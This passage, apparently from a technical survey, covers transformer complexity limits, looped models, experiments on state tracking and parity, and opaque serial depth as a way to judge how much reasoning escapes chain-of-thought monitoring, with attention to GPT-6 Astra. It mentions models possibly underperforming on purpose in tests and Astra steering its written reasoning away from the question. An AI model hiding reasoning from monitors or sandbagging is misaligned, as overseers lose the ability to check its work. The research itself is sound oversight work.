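On the group task, the looped model with four loops and the chain-of-thought model with 16 tokens both got only 0.8%, about what random guessing among 120 rearrangements would give. The looped models needed fewer steps on every task, but the longest chains of thought were more accurate on the route and edit tasks.

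Loops lose this advantage over tokens on problems that don't divide into parallel parts. Saunshi and colleagues showed that a looped transformer can imitate a deterministic chain of thought with one loop per token. Polynomially many loops are therefore enough to solve every problem in P, as polynomially many tokens are, but a P-complete problem probably needs nearly as many loops as tokens.

Xu and Sato also found a task where chains of thought may work better than loops or fed-back vectors. The task is to estimate how many settings of a formula's variables make it true, when the formula is true if any one of a list of conditions holds. With 100 variables, there are $2^{100}$ settings, and random sampling is a good way to make the estimate. A model can sample in a chain of thought because it picks its tokens at random, but loops and fed-back vectors involve no randomness. The proof assumes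 that some approximate counting problems have fast random algorithms but no fast deterministic ones. Most complexity theorists expect that fast algorithms don't need randomness, which would make this assumption false. A developer could also remove the difference by giving the looped model random numbers as input.

A loop takes more arithmetic than generating a token, because it recomputes the vectors at every position, while generating a token computes them only at the new position. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take a similar amount of time. When a model generates a token, it spends most of the time fetching stored vectors from memory, which leaves much of the processor idle. A loop uses the processor more fully. In training, chain of thought has the advantage if written solutions are available, because the model can process all their tokens in a single pass, while every loop adds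 another run through the block.

A model can also combine looping with chain of thought. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* constructs transformers that run $L$ loops for each token they write. With three loops, for example, the model simulates steps 6, 7 and 8 of a program in one pass and writes down only the state before step 9. The next pass covers steps 9, 10 and 11.

This makes both the chain and the context window shorter by a factor of $L$. If the program uses a million cells of memory and $L$ is 1,000, the window shrinks from about a million positions to 1,000, ignoring constants. But the total number of loops that must run in order stays the same. The amount of stored data also stays the same, because the model keeps separate vectors for every loop at each position. The construction also assumes that the input is already stored in the right places, and the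 paper doesn't show that reading an ordinary prompt would put it there.

The length of a written chain therefore doesn't reliably measure how much sequential computation a looped model has done. But such a model may be hard to train. Ordinary training rewards correct tokens, so with 1,000 loops per token it would check only one step in every thousand. The paper conjectures that this could prevent pretraining from finding such computations, but it doesn't include an experiment.

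## Experiments on small trained transformers

The theorems about TC0 cover every possible setting of a transformer's weights, while an experiment tests only the settings that training finds. A small model may fail at a task because its architecture cannot do it, or because training missed weights that would have worked. Success is weak evidence too, because a fixed-depth model can succeed on inputs up to some length without contradicting the theorems. The most informative experiments therefore compare a task that is probably outside TC0 with a similar task inside it.

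### Training with and without written steps

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested their theory of chains of thought on transformers with 1 to 12 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Three of their tasks seem to need many steps in sequence: combining rearrangements of five objects, computing the output of a circuit, and repeated squaring. In repeated squaring, the model gets a starting number such as 2 and a prime such as 997. It has to repeatedly square the number and take the remainder after dividing by the prime, which gives 4, 16, 256, 731 and so on. Cryptographers assume that this has no parallel shortcut, but only for much larger numbers. The fourth task, adding numbers modulo 7 or modulo 2 (which is the same as computing parity), is in TC0.

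Each model trained on a million batches of 64 new examples. The table shows the results for models that had to give the answer immediately, when training rewarded only that answer.

| Task | Layers | Short inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 100% at length 7 | 50% at length 15, the same as guessing |
| Adding modulo 7 | 3 | 15% at length 7, about the same as guessing | 16% at length 15 |
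| Rearrangements of five objects | 12 | 100% for 3 rearrangements | 21% for 6, about the same as guessing |
| Repeated squaring | 12 | 52% at length 6 | 11% at length 126 |
| Output of a circuit | 12 | 100% at length 7 | 66% at length 63 |

The models did just as badly on the tasks inside TC0. There are only 32,768 strings of 15 bits, so the parity models were trained on each one about 2,000 times and still didn't memorize the answers. This failure can't be due to a limit on what the architecture can compute. Li and colleagues used a single learning rate throughout, and better tuning might have helped.

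The failure on six rearrangements doesn't show such a limit either. A trained model with only six layers can follow about 23 rearrangements, according to the formula Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their experiments. Merrill and Sabharwal gave each rearrangement its own token, whereas Li and colleagues spelled it out in digits. They also rewarded the right answer at every position and kept the best of several runs.

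Li and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison, in which they trained some models to output the partial result at each position of the input, without being able to read it back. With these hints, shallow models could add modulo 7 at moderate lengths, but their accuracy on rearrangements mostly stayed near 20%. Models that wrote the partial results as a chain of thought and read them back learned the rearrangements well with few layers. The hints contain the same information as the chain, so the chain's advantage must come from something other than that information, and the extra sequential steps are an obvious candidate.

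A larger study found a similar gap on a task inside TC0, so the limits of TC0 can't explain it. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, used more than 200,000 training runs to measure how many examples a model needs to learn a task. To learn to add up to 20 numbers modulo 5, a six-layer transformer needed about 1,700 examples with a chain of thought and about two million with hints. A chain of thought can therefore make a task much easier to learn even if the model could in principle do the task without it.

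### How many layers a longer list needs

If tracking rearrangements is outside TC0, a transformer needs more layers for longer lists, but it might not for a task inside TC0. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested this in 2024 with three groups of 60 elements, so that the tasks differed only in how the elements combine. The first group was the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The second was a solvable group in which order also matters, and the third was addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. For each sequence length, they recorded the smallest number of layers that gave over 90% accuracy on new sequences.

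Transformers needed more layers for longer lists with both the rearrangements and the solvable group, even though the solvable group task is inside TC0. Needing more layers for longer lists therefore does not prove that a task lies outside TC0. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal suggested that transformers may be able to solve only part of TC0, or that the right weights may exist but be hard to find by training.

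Earlier theoretical work makes the first reason less likely. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) constructed constant-depth transformers for every finite-state machine whose groups are all solvable. However, the width of the general construction grows doubly exponentially with the number of states.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's later experiment, models needed about five more layers each time the length doubled, which fits the theory closely. A straight line relating the number of layers to the logarithm of the length explains 93% of the variation across seven depths. But they trained the models only on the 60 rearrangements, with no solvable group for comparison, so the result can't show whether the models needed the extra layers because of the TC0 limit or because of how transformers learn.

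Newer experiments confirm that transformers with a fixed number of layers fail even on short lists, and some also show that depth alone isn't enough. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), an ordinary transformer learned to combine up to six rearrangements of five objects. With 12 or more, it did no better than chance, even after eight times as much training. A model that fed its internal vectors back into itself did better, but it failed on lists longer than those in its training data.

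*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) tested a looped transformer that ran its block once for every input symbol. It had enough sequential steps to follow the list one move at a time but still made mistakes. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, became less accurate as the lists got longer. Ordinary transformers with two and six layers failed even at the lengths they had trained on. The models were small (the transformers used vectors of 128 numbers) and trained for only 20,000 steps, so some of these failures might disappear with more training.

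State-space models show a similar gap between what an architecture can do and what it learns. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) works out which solvable groups a given number of layers can track when the state updates are diagonal, as in Mamba. Trained models with several layers fall clearly short of that theoretical limit on groups where the order of operations matters.

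### What the trained models compute

Researchers can also look inside a model to see which method it has learned. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, two families of small language models, to track rearrangements of three and five objects. They generated a million 100-move sequences for each task and used 90% of them to train the models to predict the arrangement after every move.

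To find out where the model stored its intermediate results, researchers changed the first move of a sequence and ran the model again. At one layer, they then replaced the vectors at the earliest positions with those from the original run and checked whether the original answer came back. In low layers, restoring a few positions was enough. In higher layers, the number of positions they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, because the effect of the first move had already spread to later positions.

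This is expected if the model combines neighboring groups of moves, so that each layer doubles the number of moves a position covers. In one group of models, the evidence matched this method. In another, early layers computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which halves the number of possible arrangements, and later layers determined the exact arrangement by combining groups. Sometimes only the order of the training data determined which method a model learned.

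Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any model followed the moves one at a time. Nor did they find evidence that any model used a constant-depth method for three objects, although it could have worked out the final arrangement by counting. This supports the second reason that Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal gave for their result on the solvable group. If training leads transformers to combine groups of moves even where counting would do, they will need more layers for longer lists whether or not the task is in TC0. The tests can rule out methods, but Li, Guo and Andreas point out that a match doesn't prove that a model uses exactly that method.

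### Shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Liu, Ash and colleagues call a transformer's method a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the number of steps it replaces. Combining groups is a shortcut because it handles $T$ moves in about $\log_2 T$ rounds. Some shortcuts need far fewer layers. Suppose someone walks left and right along a row of cells with a wall at each end, and a step into a wall does nothing. Two layers are enough to find where the walker ends up, however long the walk and the row are.

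In experiments, shallow transformers with standard training learned shortcuts for simulating a wide variety of finite-state machines, which the theory gave no particular reason to expect. But the models often failed on inputs unlike their training data, including longer ones.

To compute the parity of a bit string, one layer of attention can count the 1s, and a feed-forward block can then look up whether the count is even. In random strings of 100 bits, the count is between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time. Training on such strings therefore provides almost no examples with a count of 90, and a model can learn the right answers up to 65 without learning to continue the pattern. A recurrent network that only flips a stored bit at every 1 doesn't have this problem.

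The models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained were also almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. Models that combined groups from the start generally did better on longer lists than those that computed parity (even or odd) first.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found a related problem at the lengths used in training. Transformers learned a task fairly efficiently at one length but needed far more data for a mixture of lengths. Examples of one length helped little with another and sometimes made it harder to learn, which suggests that the models learned a separate method for each length. Recurrent networks used the same update at every step, so examples of any length helped with the others. But they did poorly when they had to write their chain of thought after reading the whole input, because a fixed-size state can't easily hold a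 long list.

A shortcut can also fail on some ordinary inputs and still get many right. In the prerequisite-tree experiments by Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, the transformer did no better than a network that only counted mastered skills. When they shuffled the skills before showing them to the transformer, its accuracy didn't change, so it was ignoring which skills belonged together. For a tree with 729 skills, applying the correct rule to shuffled skills gives the right answer only 56.4% of the time.

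Liu, Ash and colleagues got transformers to learn the step-by-step method by training them to write down each state and to attend mainly to recent tokens. This method is slower than the shortcut but works on unfamiliar inputs. Training data can also affect which method a model learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) argues that for finding routes, transformers learn a real algorithm only from the right data.

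### Why parity is hard to learn

Transformers can compute parity, but researchers have repeatedly found that these models struggle to learn it on long inputs. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that even when a model is large enough for a task, a rugged loss landscape can keep gradient descent from finding the right weights.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this using sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the answer. For parity, every change flips the answer, so a string of 101 bits has a sensitivity of 101. For majority, a change matters only when the vote is nearly tied, so the average sensitivity over all strings of 101 bits is about 8.

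In a transformer, each token of a long input usually has only a small influence on the result. To compute parity, a model has to amplify each of these small influences enough to flip the answer, which requires finely tuned weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that such weights lie in a very steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to them make the model much worse. In their experiments, the minimum for parity got steeper as inputs got longer, but the minimum for majority did not. Training is unlikely to find such a narrow minimum or stay in it.

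This also helps explain why a chain of thought is so useful for parity. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, every step depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit. Amiri and colleagues note that the minimum is then much less steep. The chain makes the function easier to learn, even though the model doesn't need the extra depth.

### Tasks in which no small part gives a clue

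*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe et al., 2024) identifies another obstacle to learning, called the globality barrier. A task's globality degree is roughly the smallest number of tokens that, combined with how often each token appears, give useful information about the answer. When this number is high, small groups of tokens provide no useful signal for training.

For example, suppose 24 one-way streets connect 24 towns, either in one loop or in two loops of 12, and the model has to determine which. Any set of 11 streets is equally likely in both cases. You need to look at 12 or more to have a chance of seeing a closed loop. A model that has learned half of the right method may therefore do no better than one that has learned nothing, in which case gradient descent has no direction to follow.

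Parity of the whole input is not hard in terms of globality, because the number of 1s determines the answer. Sensitivity and globality therefore measure different kinds of difficulty, and neither depends on whether TC0 equals NC1.

According to Abbe and colleagues, letting a model write freely before answering doesn't remove the globality barrier. Training it on suitable intermediate steps can, because each step then depends on only a few tokens, but the model may still fail on problems longer than those it was trained on. To address this, they propose an "inductive" scratchpad, which uses special tokens to separate the states so that the model computes each one from the last in the same way. These results concern transformers trained from scratch. A model that has already learned useful steps from other data starts with an advantage.

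A model trained only on final answers may never learn which intermediate steps to write, even when some setting of its weights would produce the right chain of thought.

### Which theory predicts the Sudoku results

Brösamle and Eckstein compared two theoretical models by asking which is more useful for fixing a failing transformer. They trained transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a standard search, which fills in a cell, continues, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. The transformers used vectors of 512 numbers and trained on 20 billion tokens.

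Six layers were enough if the model summarized its progress every 512 tokens. Without summaries, a six-layer model trained on puzzles that took up to 16,384 tokens did badly even on puzzles that took well under that many. For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction suggests raising the precision, while Brösamle and Eckstein's suggests adding layers.

Changing from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, while increasing the number of layers from six to eight solved the problem. This suggests that the construction with more layers is the better guide to practice. But the added layers gave the model a third more layer weights, so the result doesn't show whether depth or size made the difference. A wider six-layer model would have been a useful comparison. Longer training also helped the six-layer model a little, so it probably hadn't reached a strict limit.

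The summaries also helped with much longer problems. The 12-layer model trained only on puzzles that took up to 4,096 tokens, but it solved most of the hardest puzzles, which took millions. It also solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles. Each stretch between summaries looks much like those in training, even if the whole search is far longer. The summaries therefore avoid the failures on longer inputs described above, but only for problems whose current state fits in a short summary. Brösamle and Eckstein caution that their theory still overestimates what transformers learn on finite-state tasks.

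### From rearrangements to language

In most of these experiments, the moves are random and each one affects the answer. Ordinary text is easier to track. If a story says where Anna put her keys each time she moved them, only the last mention matters, and a single attention layer can look it up. Tracking is hard when each change depends on the current state, as in "swap the contents of the two boxes".

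How a problem is written also affects its difficulty. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that if each move lists only its starting and ending squares, following a chess game is as hard as tracking rearrangements of five objects. Their proof uses sequences of 12 legal moves that swap two pieces and leave the rest of the board unchanged. Players hardly ever make such moves, and standard chess notation also names the piece that moved. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal add that a well-known test of whether language models can track objects isn't NC1-complete in its usual format, though a small change to the format makes it so.

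Code is more likely to require hard tracking, since a program can swap variables many times before printing one. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper about a language model that combines attention with recurrent layers, uses this as an example of a next token that a fixed-depth transformer can't always predict if TC0 ≠ NC1. It says only that similar problems could "conceivably" arise in predicting natural text. Li, Guo and Andreas found methods for tracking rearrangements, but likewise leave open whether language models use those methods for situations described in words.

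## Measurements on deployed language models

Commercial models are far larger than the ones in these experiments, and their developers often keep the number of layers secret. Researchers can estimate how much sequential work such a model can do in one pass by testing how hard a problem it can solve without writing anything before its answer. If they know the architecture, they can also count the steps in its longest chain of calculations.

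### Math problems answered at once

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, had language models answer easy math problems immediately, without a chain of thought. He reported the results as a time horizon, a measure that the evaluator METR introduced for longer tasks. The horizon is the estimated time a person would need for a problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving, based on a curve relating human time to the model's chance of success. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the trend was for horizons to double about every nine months.

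The human times are the weakest part of this method because Greenblatt didn't time anyone. He asked Opus 4.5, this time with a chain of thought, to estimate how long the median participant in the AIME, an American high-school competition, would take. He found the estimates roughly reasonable. If they were all double the true times, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

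The UK AI Security Institute made a similar measurement on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a result of 30.9 minutes on math competition problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an 8.6-fold increase, which would take about 28 months at the rate Greenblatt found. The institute warns that the figure may be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

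OpenAI's own tests also show that, with reasoning switched off, Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models, including some that require an immediate numeric answer. The numeric tasks are the most informative because the model can't move its working into a tool call or a long final answer. A number takes only a few tokens, so nearly all the work has to happen in the pass that produces the first token.

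Such tests are hard to standardize. Sheffield and colleagues discuss the problem in connection with *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Gould and others that estimates these horizons for frontier models. A model that has to answer immediately may not use its full ability, or may deliberately underperform, which makes the measured horizon too low. Researchers could train the model to answer such problems directly, but it might learn new skills in the process, which would make the measured horizon too high.

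### Questions that chain several facts

Astra's score made Subramani suspect that the test problems were in its training data. He wrote 24 new prompts, most of which required chaining several facts, and told Astra and Sol to give the answer as their first token. He ran each prompt at least 20 times per model and checked that OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens.

Four of his questions form a series. In the shortest, the model has to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The other three describe Belgrade indirectly, so the model has to work out the city first.

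| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last national capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the last national capital down the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage chains of four or five steps when at least one step needs a fairly rare fact, while Sol manages two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Neither model ever decoded a short message in a simple cipher.

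These percentages overstate what the models work out, because some correct answers could be guesses. Most surnames have four to ten letters, which leaves about seven plausible elements, so 20% on the longest question is little better than picking one at random. But guessing can't explain 62% or 70%. Subramani no longer strongly suspects that training on test problems explains Astra's lead, since he had just made up many of the questions. His test can't show whether Astra had seen the math problems, though, so the 30.9 minutes could still be too high.

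### Defining opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest calculation it can do without an intermediate step that people can read. This measurement doesn't need test questions.

To define it exactly, they treat a whole response as one large circuit. Each generated token comes from another copy of the network, and wires carry the tokens from earlier copies into later ones. Some nodes of this circuit count as readable, such as the written tokens. For a readable node $u$, let $f_u$ be the function that computes it from other readable nodes. The opaque serial depth is then

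$$\max_{u}\ \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit that computes $f_u$ and $P$ is any path through it. The size of $C$ must be polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, which rules out huge lookup tables.

A gate may add or multiply two numbers, take the larger of the two, or apply a function such as the exponential to one number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

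- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them in two rounds and sets negative results to zero, which takes 4 steps.
- The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but keeps negative results, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. Nobody can find the shallowest possible circuit for a large network, so researchers count the steps in a circuit that follows the network's structure. The true depth can be lower than this count but not higher.

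Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these upper bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, whose architecture is public. $T$ is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Depth | Depth at the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

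Doubling the length of the text adds at most 20 steps. The increase is small partly because most Gemma layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens. In the 1B model, only 4 of the 26 layers attend to the whole text.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates the bounds in seconds. Its results are about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some shortcuts. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many feed-forward blocks for each token. The model had 91 billion parameters, used 11 billion of them per token, and had a calculated depth of 4,096. Gemma 3 12B uses about as many parameters per token, but the program calculates its depth as 11,268. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower for their size. However, the mixture-of-experts model also had only 28 layers, compared with 48 in Gemma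 3 12B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

### Counting the steps in one layer

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research derived the general depth formula given earlier in the discussion of width. Most of the steps it counts come from long sums. If each gate has two inputs, adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds. The table breaks down the steps in one layer with vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, assuming attention heads of 128 numbers and a feed-forward block four times as wide as the vectors.

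| Part of the layer | Numbers to add | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 8,192 | 13 |
| Attention scores | 128 | 7 |
| Weighted average over the text | 131,072 | 17 |
| Matrix that combines the heads | 8,192 | 13 |
| First feed-forward matrix | 8,192 | 13 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 32,768 | 15 |
| Exponentials, normalization and the rest | | 8 |
| Total | | 86 |

Eighty such layers give the 6,880 steps mentioned earlier. Doubling the width adds one step to four of the sums in each layer, while doubling the text length adds one step to only one sum per layer.

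This depth differs from depth in TC0, where a gate can have any number of inputs and the length of the text doesn't affect the depth. It therefore makes no sense to compare the 6,880 steps with the 3,923 levels calculated earlier for an 80-layer model, where each wire carried a single bit.

Two counts can disagree even when both use two-input gates. Sheffield and colleagues put the depth of Gemma 3 1B at 1,954 steps, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. The main reason is that Sheffield and colleagues let a single gate compute any function of two 32-bit values. One such gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and set a negative sum to zero, which takes three steps under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition. A depth therefore means little by itself, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers with secret architectures report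 their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

### How depth has grown

By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open-weight model that reasons in a written chain of thought has a depth of more than 17,000. They don't know the depth of closed models but would be surprised if any had more than twice that.

Developers have made models larger much faster than they have made them deeper. Across open models, depth is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, those a model uses for each token, raised to the power 0.26. A model with 16 times as many active parameters is therefore only about twice as deep. To project the trend, Sheffield and colleagues assume that the computing power for training the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year and that active parameters grow with its square root. Depth would then increase by a factor of

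$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

each year and double every three to four years.

Two recent Chinese models are deeper than their layer counts suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small tables of numbers, which adds about 200 steps in each of its 61 layers, or 12,200 in total. Each of these operations takes only 16 numbers as input and uses nothing the model learned, so it can't do serious reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues therefore consider the high figure a flaw in their definition of depth. Without these operations, a different path becomes the longest, and it is 25% shorter. Kimi K3's extra depth comes from DeltaNet-style layers, which carry a learned state along the text. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat more worrying, though probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers.

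These differences are small compared with the effect of no longer passing a model's intermediate results through text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how depth grows for several designs. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width, $T$ the number of tokens and $K$ the number of reasoning steps. The formulas omit constant factors.

| How the model passes on its results | Opaque serial depth |
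|---|---|
| Attention and written tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| A recurrent state along the text, and written tokens | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Vectors fed back in as input, as in Coconut | $LK(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Unreadable memory that it keeps from one conversation to the next | No limit |

If the 80-layer model above reasoned for 1,000 steps in fed-back vectors, its depth would rise from 6,880 to almost seven million.

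The result depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if it belongs to the vocabulary the model learned from human text and the developer hasn't turned it into a code for something else, such as the model's internal vectors. Developers can check this before training starts. But under this rule, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary training gradually turns it into gibberish. The measure shows how much a model could compute between written tokens, whether or not people can understand them.

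### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would also make less of its thinking visible. Two days later, Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth, also called looping, and reported that OpenAI used it for only part of the model.

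OpenAI has confirmed less than this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the computation graph of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's. He promised more details about the architecture later. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would amount to admitting that Astra loops. But the system card's training section doesn't mention loops, and Sheffield and colleagues attribute the claim to press reports.

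Pachocki's figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4's depth is secret too. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's other recent models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models before it. At the usual growth rate, an increase that large would take between three and a half and five and a half years.

It also matters whether the figure describes a single token or a whole response. Suppose a model runs a block of layers ten times per token but saves memory by keeping the stored vectors of only five runs. The sixth run then overwrites what the first one stored. In its first run, the next token therefore reads results from the previous token's sixth run, and its own sixth run stores new results that depend on them. This chain of dependent runs grows by at least five with every token, regardless of the text. Sheffield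 and colleagues confirm that depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens if a looped model shares stored vectors between runs in this way. There is no evidence that Astra does this, but Pachocki's figure rules it out only if it covers the whole response.

Raschka calls the loop a "tiny architectural tweak" and disputes that it necessarily hides any reasoning. Greenblatt, cited in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), says the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and use many more loops.

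### How readable Astra's reasoning is

OpenAI confirms that people can learn less from Astra's chain of thought than from Sol's. It tests this by giving a second model the chain of thought and asking it what Astra did, for example whether it used a hint or cheated on a coding task. The second model does worse with Astra, mainly because Astra's chains of thought are shorter, more often empty, and often leave out the evidence. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, most of the gap disappeared for long ones, though it remained in two of the tests.

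The UK AI Security Institute found that people can generally follow Astra's written reasoning, though it is more compressed than Sol's and more often contains phrases with no clear meaning. The institute has early evidence that the reasoning gets harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its style or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one test, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The written text can't have contributed to the answer, but a question like this takes little more than one lookup in memory. OpenAI's *Safety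 overview* (2026) states that the company has seen no sign of Astra hiding longer reasoning inside ordinary text.

The cause of these changes is unclear. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and notes that this control rose together with the ability to answer without one. OpenAI doesn't say in that statement what caused the second increase. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant reason Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

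Subramani suggests how loops could help even if they add little depth. An ordinary transformer can store a fact in the weights of certain layers. If layer 30 works out that the city is Belgrade, but the facts about Belgrade's airport are in layer 20, the model can't look them up in that pass. A model that runs its layers again can look them up when it returns to layer 20. A loop also passes on whole vectors, which hold far more information than a single token. If he is right, two models with the same number of steps could differ greatly in how many facts they can chain, and a limit on depth would be less reassuring than it seems. Testing this would require two models that differ only in whether they loop, and OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

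### Why task time and depth can diverge

The time a person needs for a task depends on the total amount of work, but a fixed number of layers limits only the part that has to happen in order. Adding 300 numbers one after another might take a person a quarter of an hour, but an attention layer can add them all at once, so a time horizon on this task would mostly measure how much a model does in parallel. By contrast, Subramani thinks someone who knows the facts could answer his questions in less than two minutes, yet Astra fails some of them despite its 30.9-minute horizon in math.

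For the same reason, an 8.6-fold longer horizon doesn't contradict Pachocki's factor of two. If a problem's steps can be combined in pairs, doubling the depth can make the longest solvable problem ten times as long. Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted formula for rearrangements implies an increase of this size from 16 to 32 layers. The steps of competition problems may not combine this way, and better training could also have raised the horizon without any change in depth.

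Memorized knowledge can also replace steps. A model that has seen a math problem before can recall the answer in one lookup, and one that has seen a similar problem can recall the method. In Subramani's series, replacing "the Danube" with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" adds a step, but Astra's accuracy fell only from 70% to 62%, which could be chance with 50 runs each. Perhaps the model links Ulm to the Danube so directly that the extra step adds almost no difficulty. When Ulm was in turn replaced with Einstein's birth city, which adds one more step, accuracy was 20%. The number of steps in a question is therefore only an upper limit on the number the model carries out.

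Opaque serial depth has the reverse problem, because it counts steps the model could take even if training never taught it to use them. Nobody has traced Astra's calculations the way Li, Guo and Andreas traced those of small transformers. None of these figures gives the length at which a deployed model must fail at a task like following the cups, because finding it would require concrete circuit bounds that theorists still lack.

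## Whether any goal needs a computation outside the bounds

A model that loses track of the cups after a few dozen swaps could still have the goal of getting the ball to a particular place. Whether there is some other goal it could not have depends on what having a goal requires. Writers on AI have mostly discussed that question in connection with the orthogonality thesis.

### The orthogonality thesis

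Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating digits of pi forever. If he is right, a machine wouldn't adopt humane goals just because it was very intelligent.

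The theorems about transformers suggest an objection to the thesis. A fixed-depth transformer can't compute anything outside TC0 in one pass. If having some goal required such a computation, no training could give the transformer that goal, and the thesis would fail for this architecture. Neither Bostrom nor Merrill and Sabharwal make this argument, which combines their claims.

Bostrom allows for some exceptions. Complex motivations take up memory, so a very unintelligent system might have no room for them. He also says an agent may not really have a goal unless the goal is integrated with the way it makes decisions, and that integration takes processing power. He claims only that the combinations are logically possible, not that they would be easy to build.

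Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, ties the thesis to computation more directly. In its strong form, an agent that pursues a goal faces no difficulty except working out which actions would achieve it. For some goals, that difficulty is overwhelming. One of his examples is making the SHA512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 scrambles any data into 512 bits, and nobody knows how to steer the result, so we couldn't figure out how to do this even if aliens paid us. He also explains that the thesis requires only one possible agent for each tractable goal, so not every architecture has to be compatible with every goal.

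*General purpose intelligence* restricts the thesis to goals "of feasible complexity", which excludes a goal that takes an agent five years to check. It defines "incompleteness" as the claim that some goals are impossible for every superintelligence people could design. A limit on single forward passes would establish incompleteness only if people couldn't design a superintelligence that runs more than one pass. The objection therefore can't refute the thesis as a claim about all possible agents, but it could still be right about fixed-depth transformers.

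### Storing, judging and choosing

An agent with a goal may have to store a description of the goal, judge whether a given history satisfies it, and choose actions that achieve it. These are different computations, and for the same goal one can be easy and another hard.

| Goal | Describing it | Judging a finished attempt | Choosing the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
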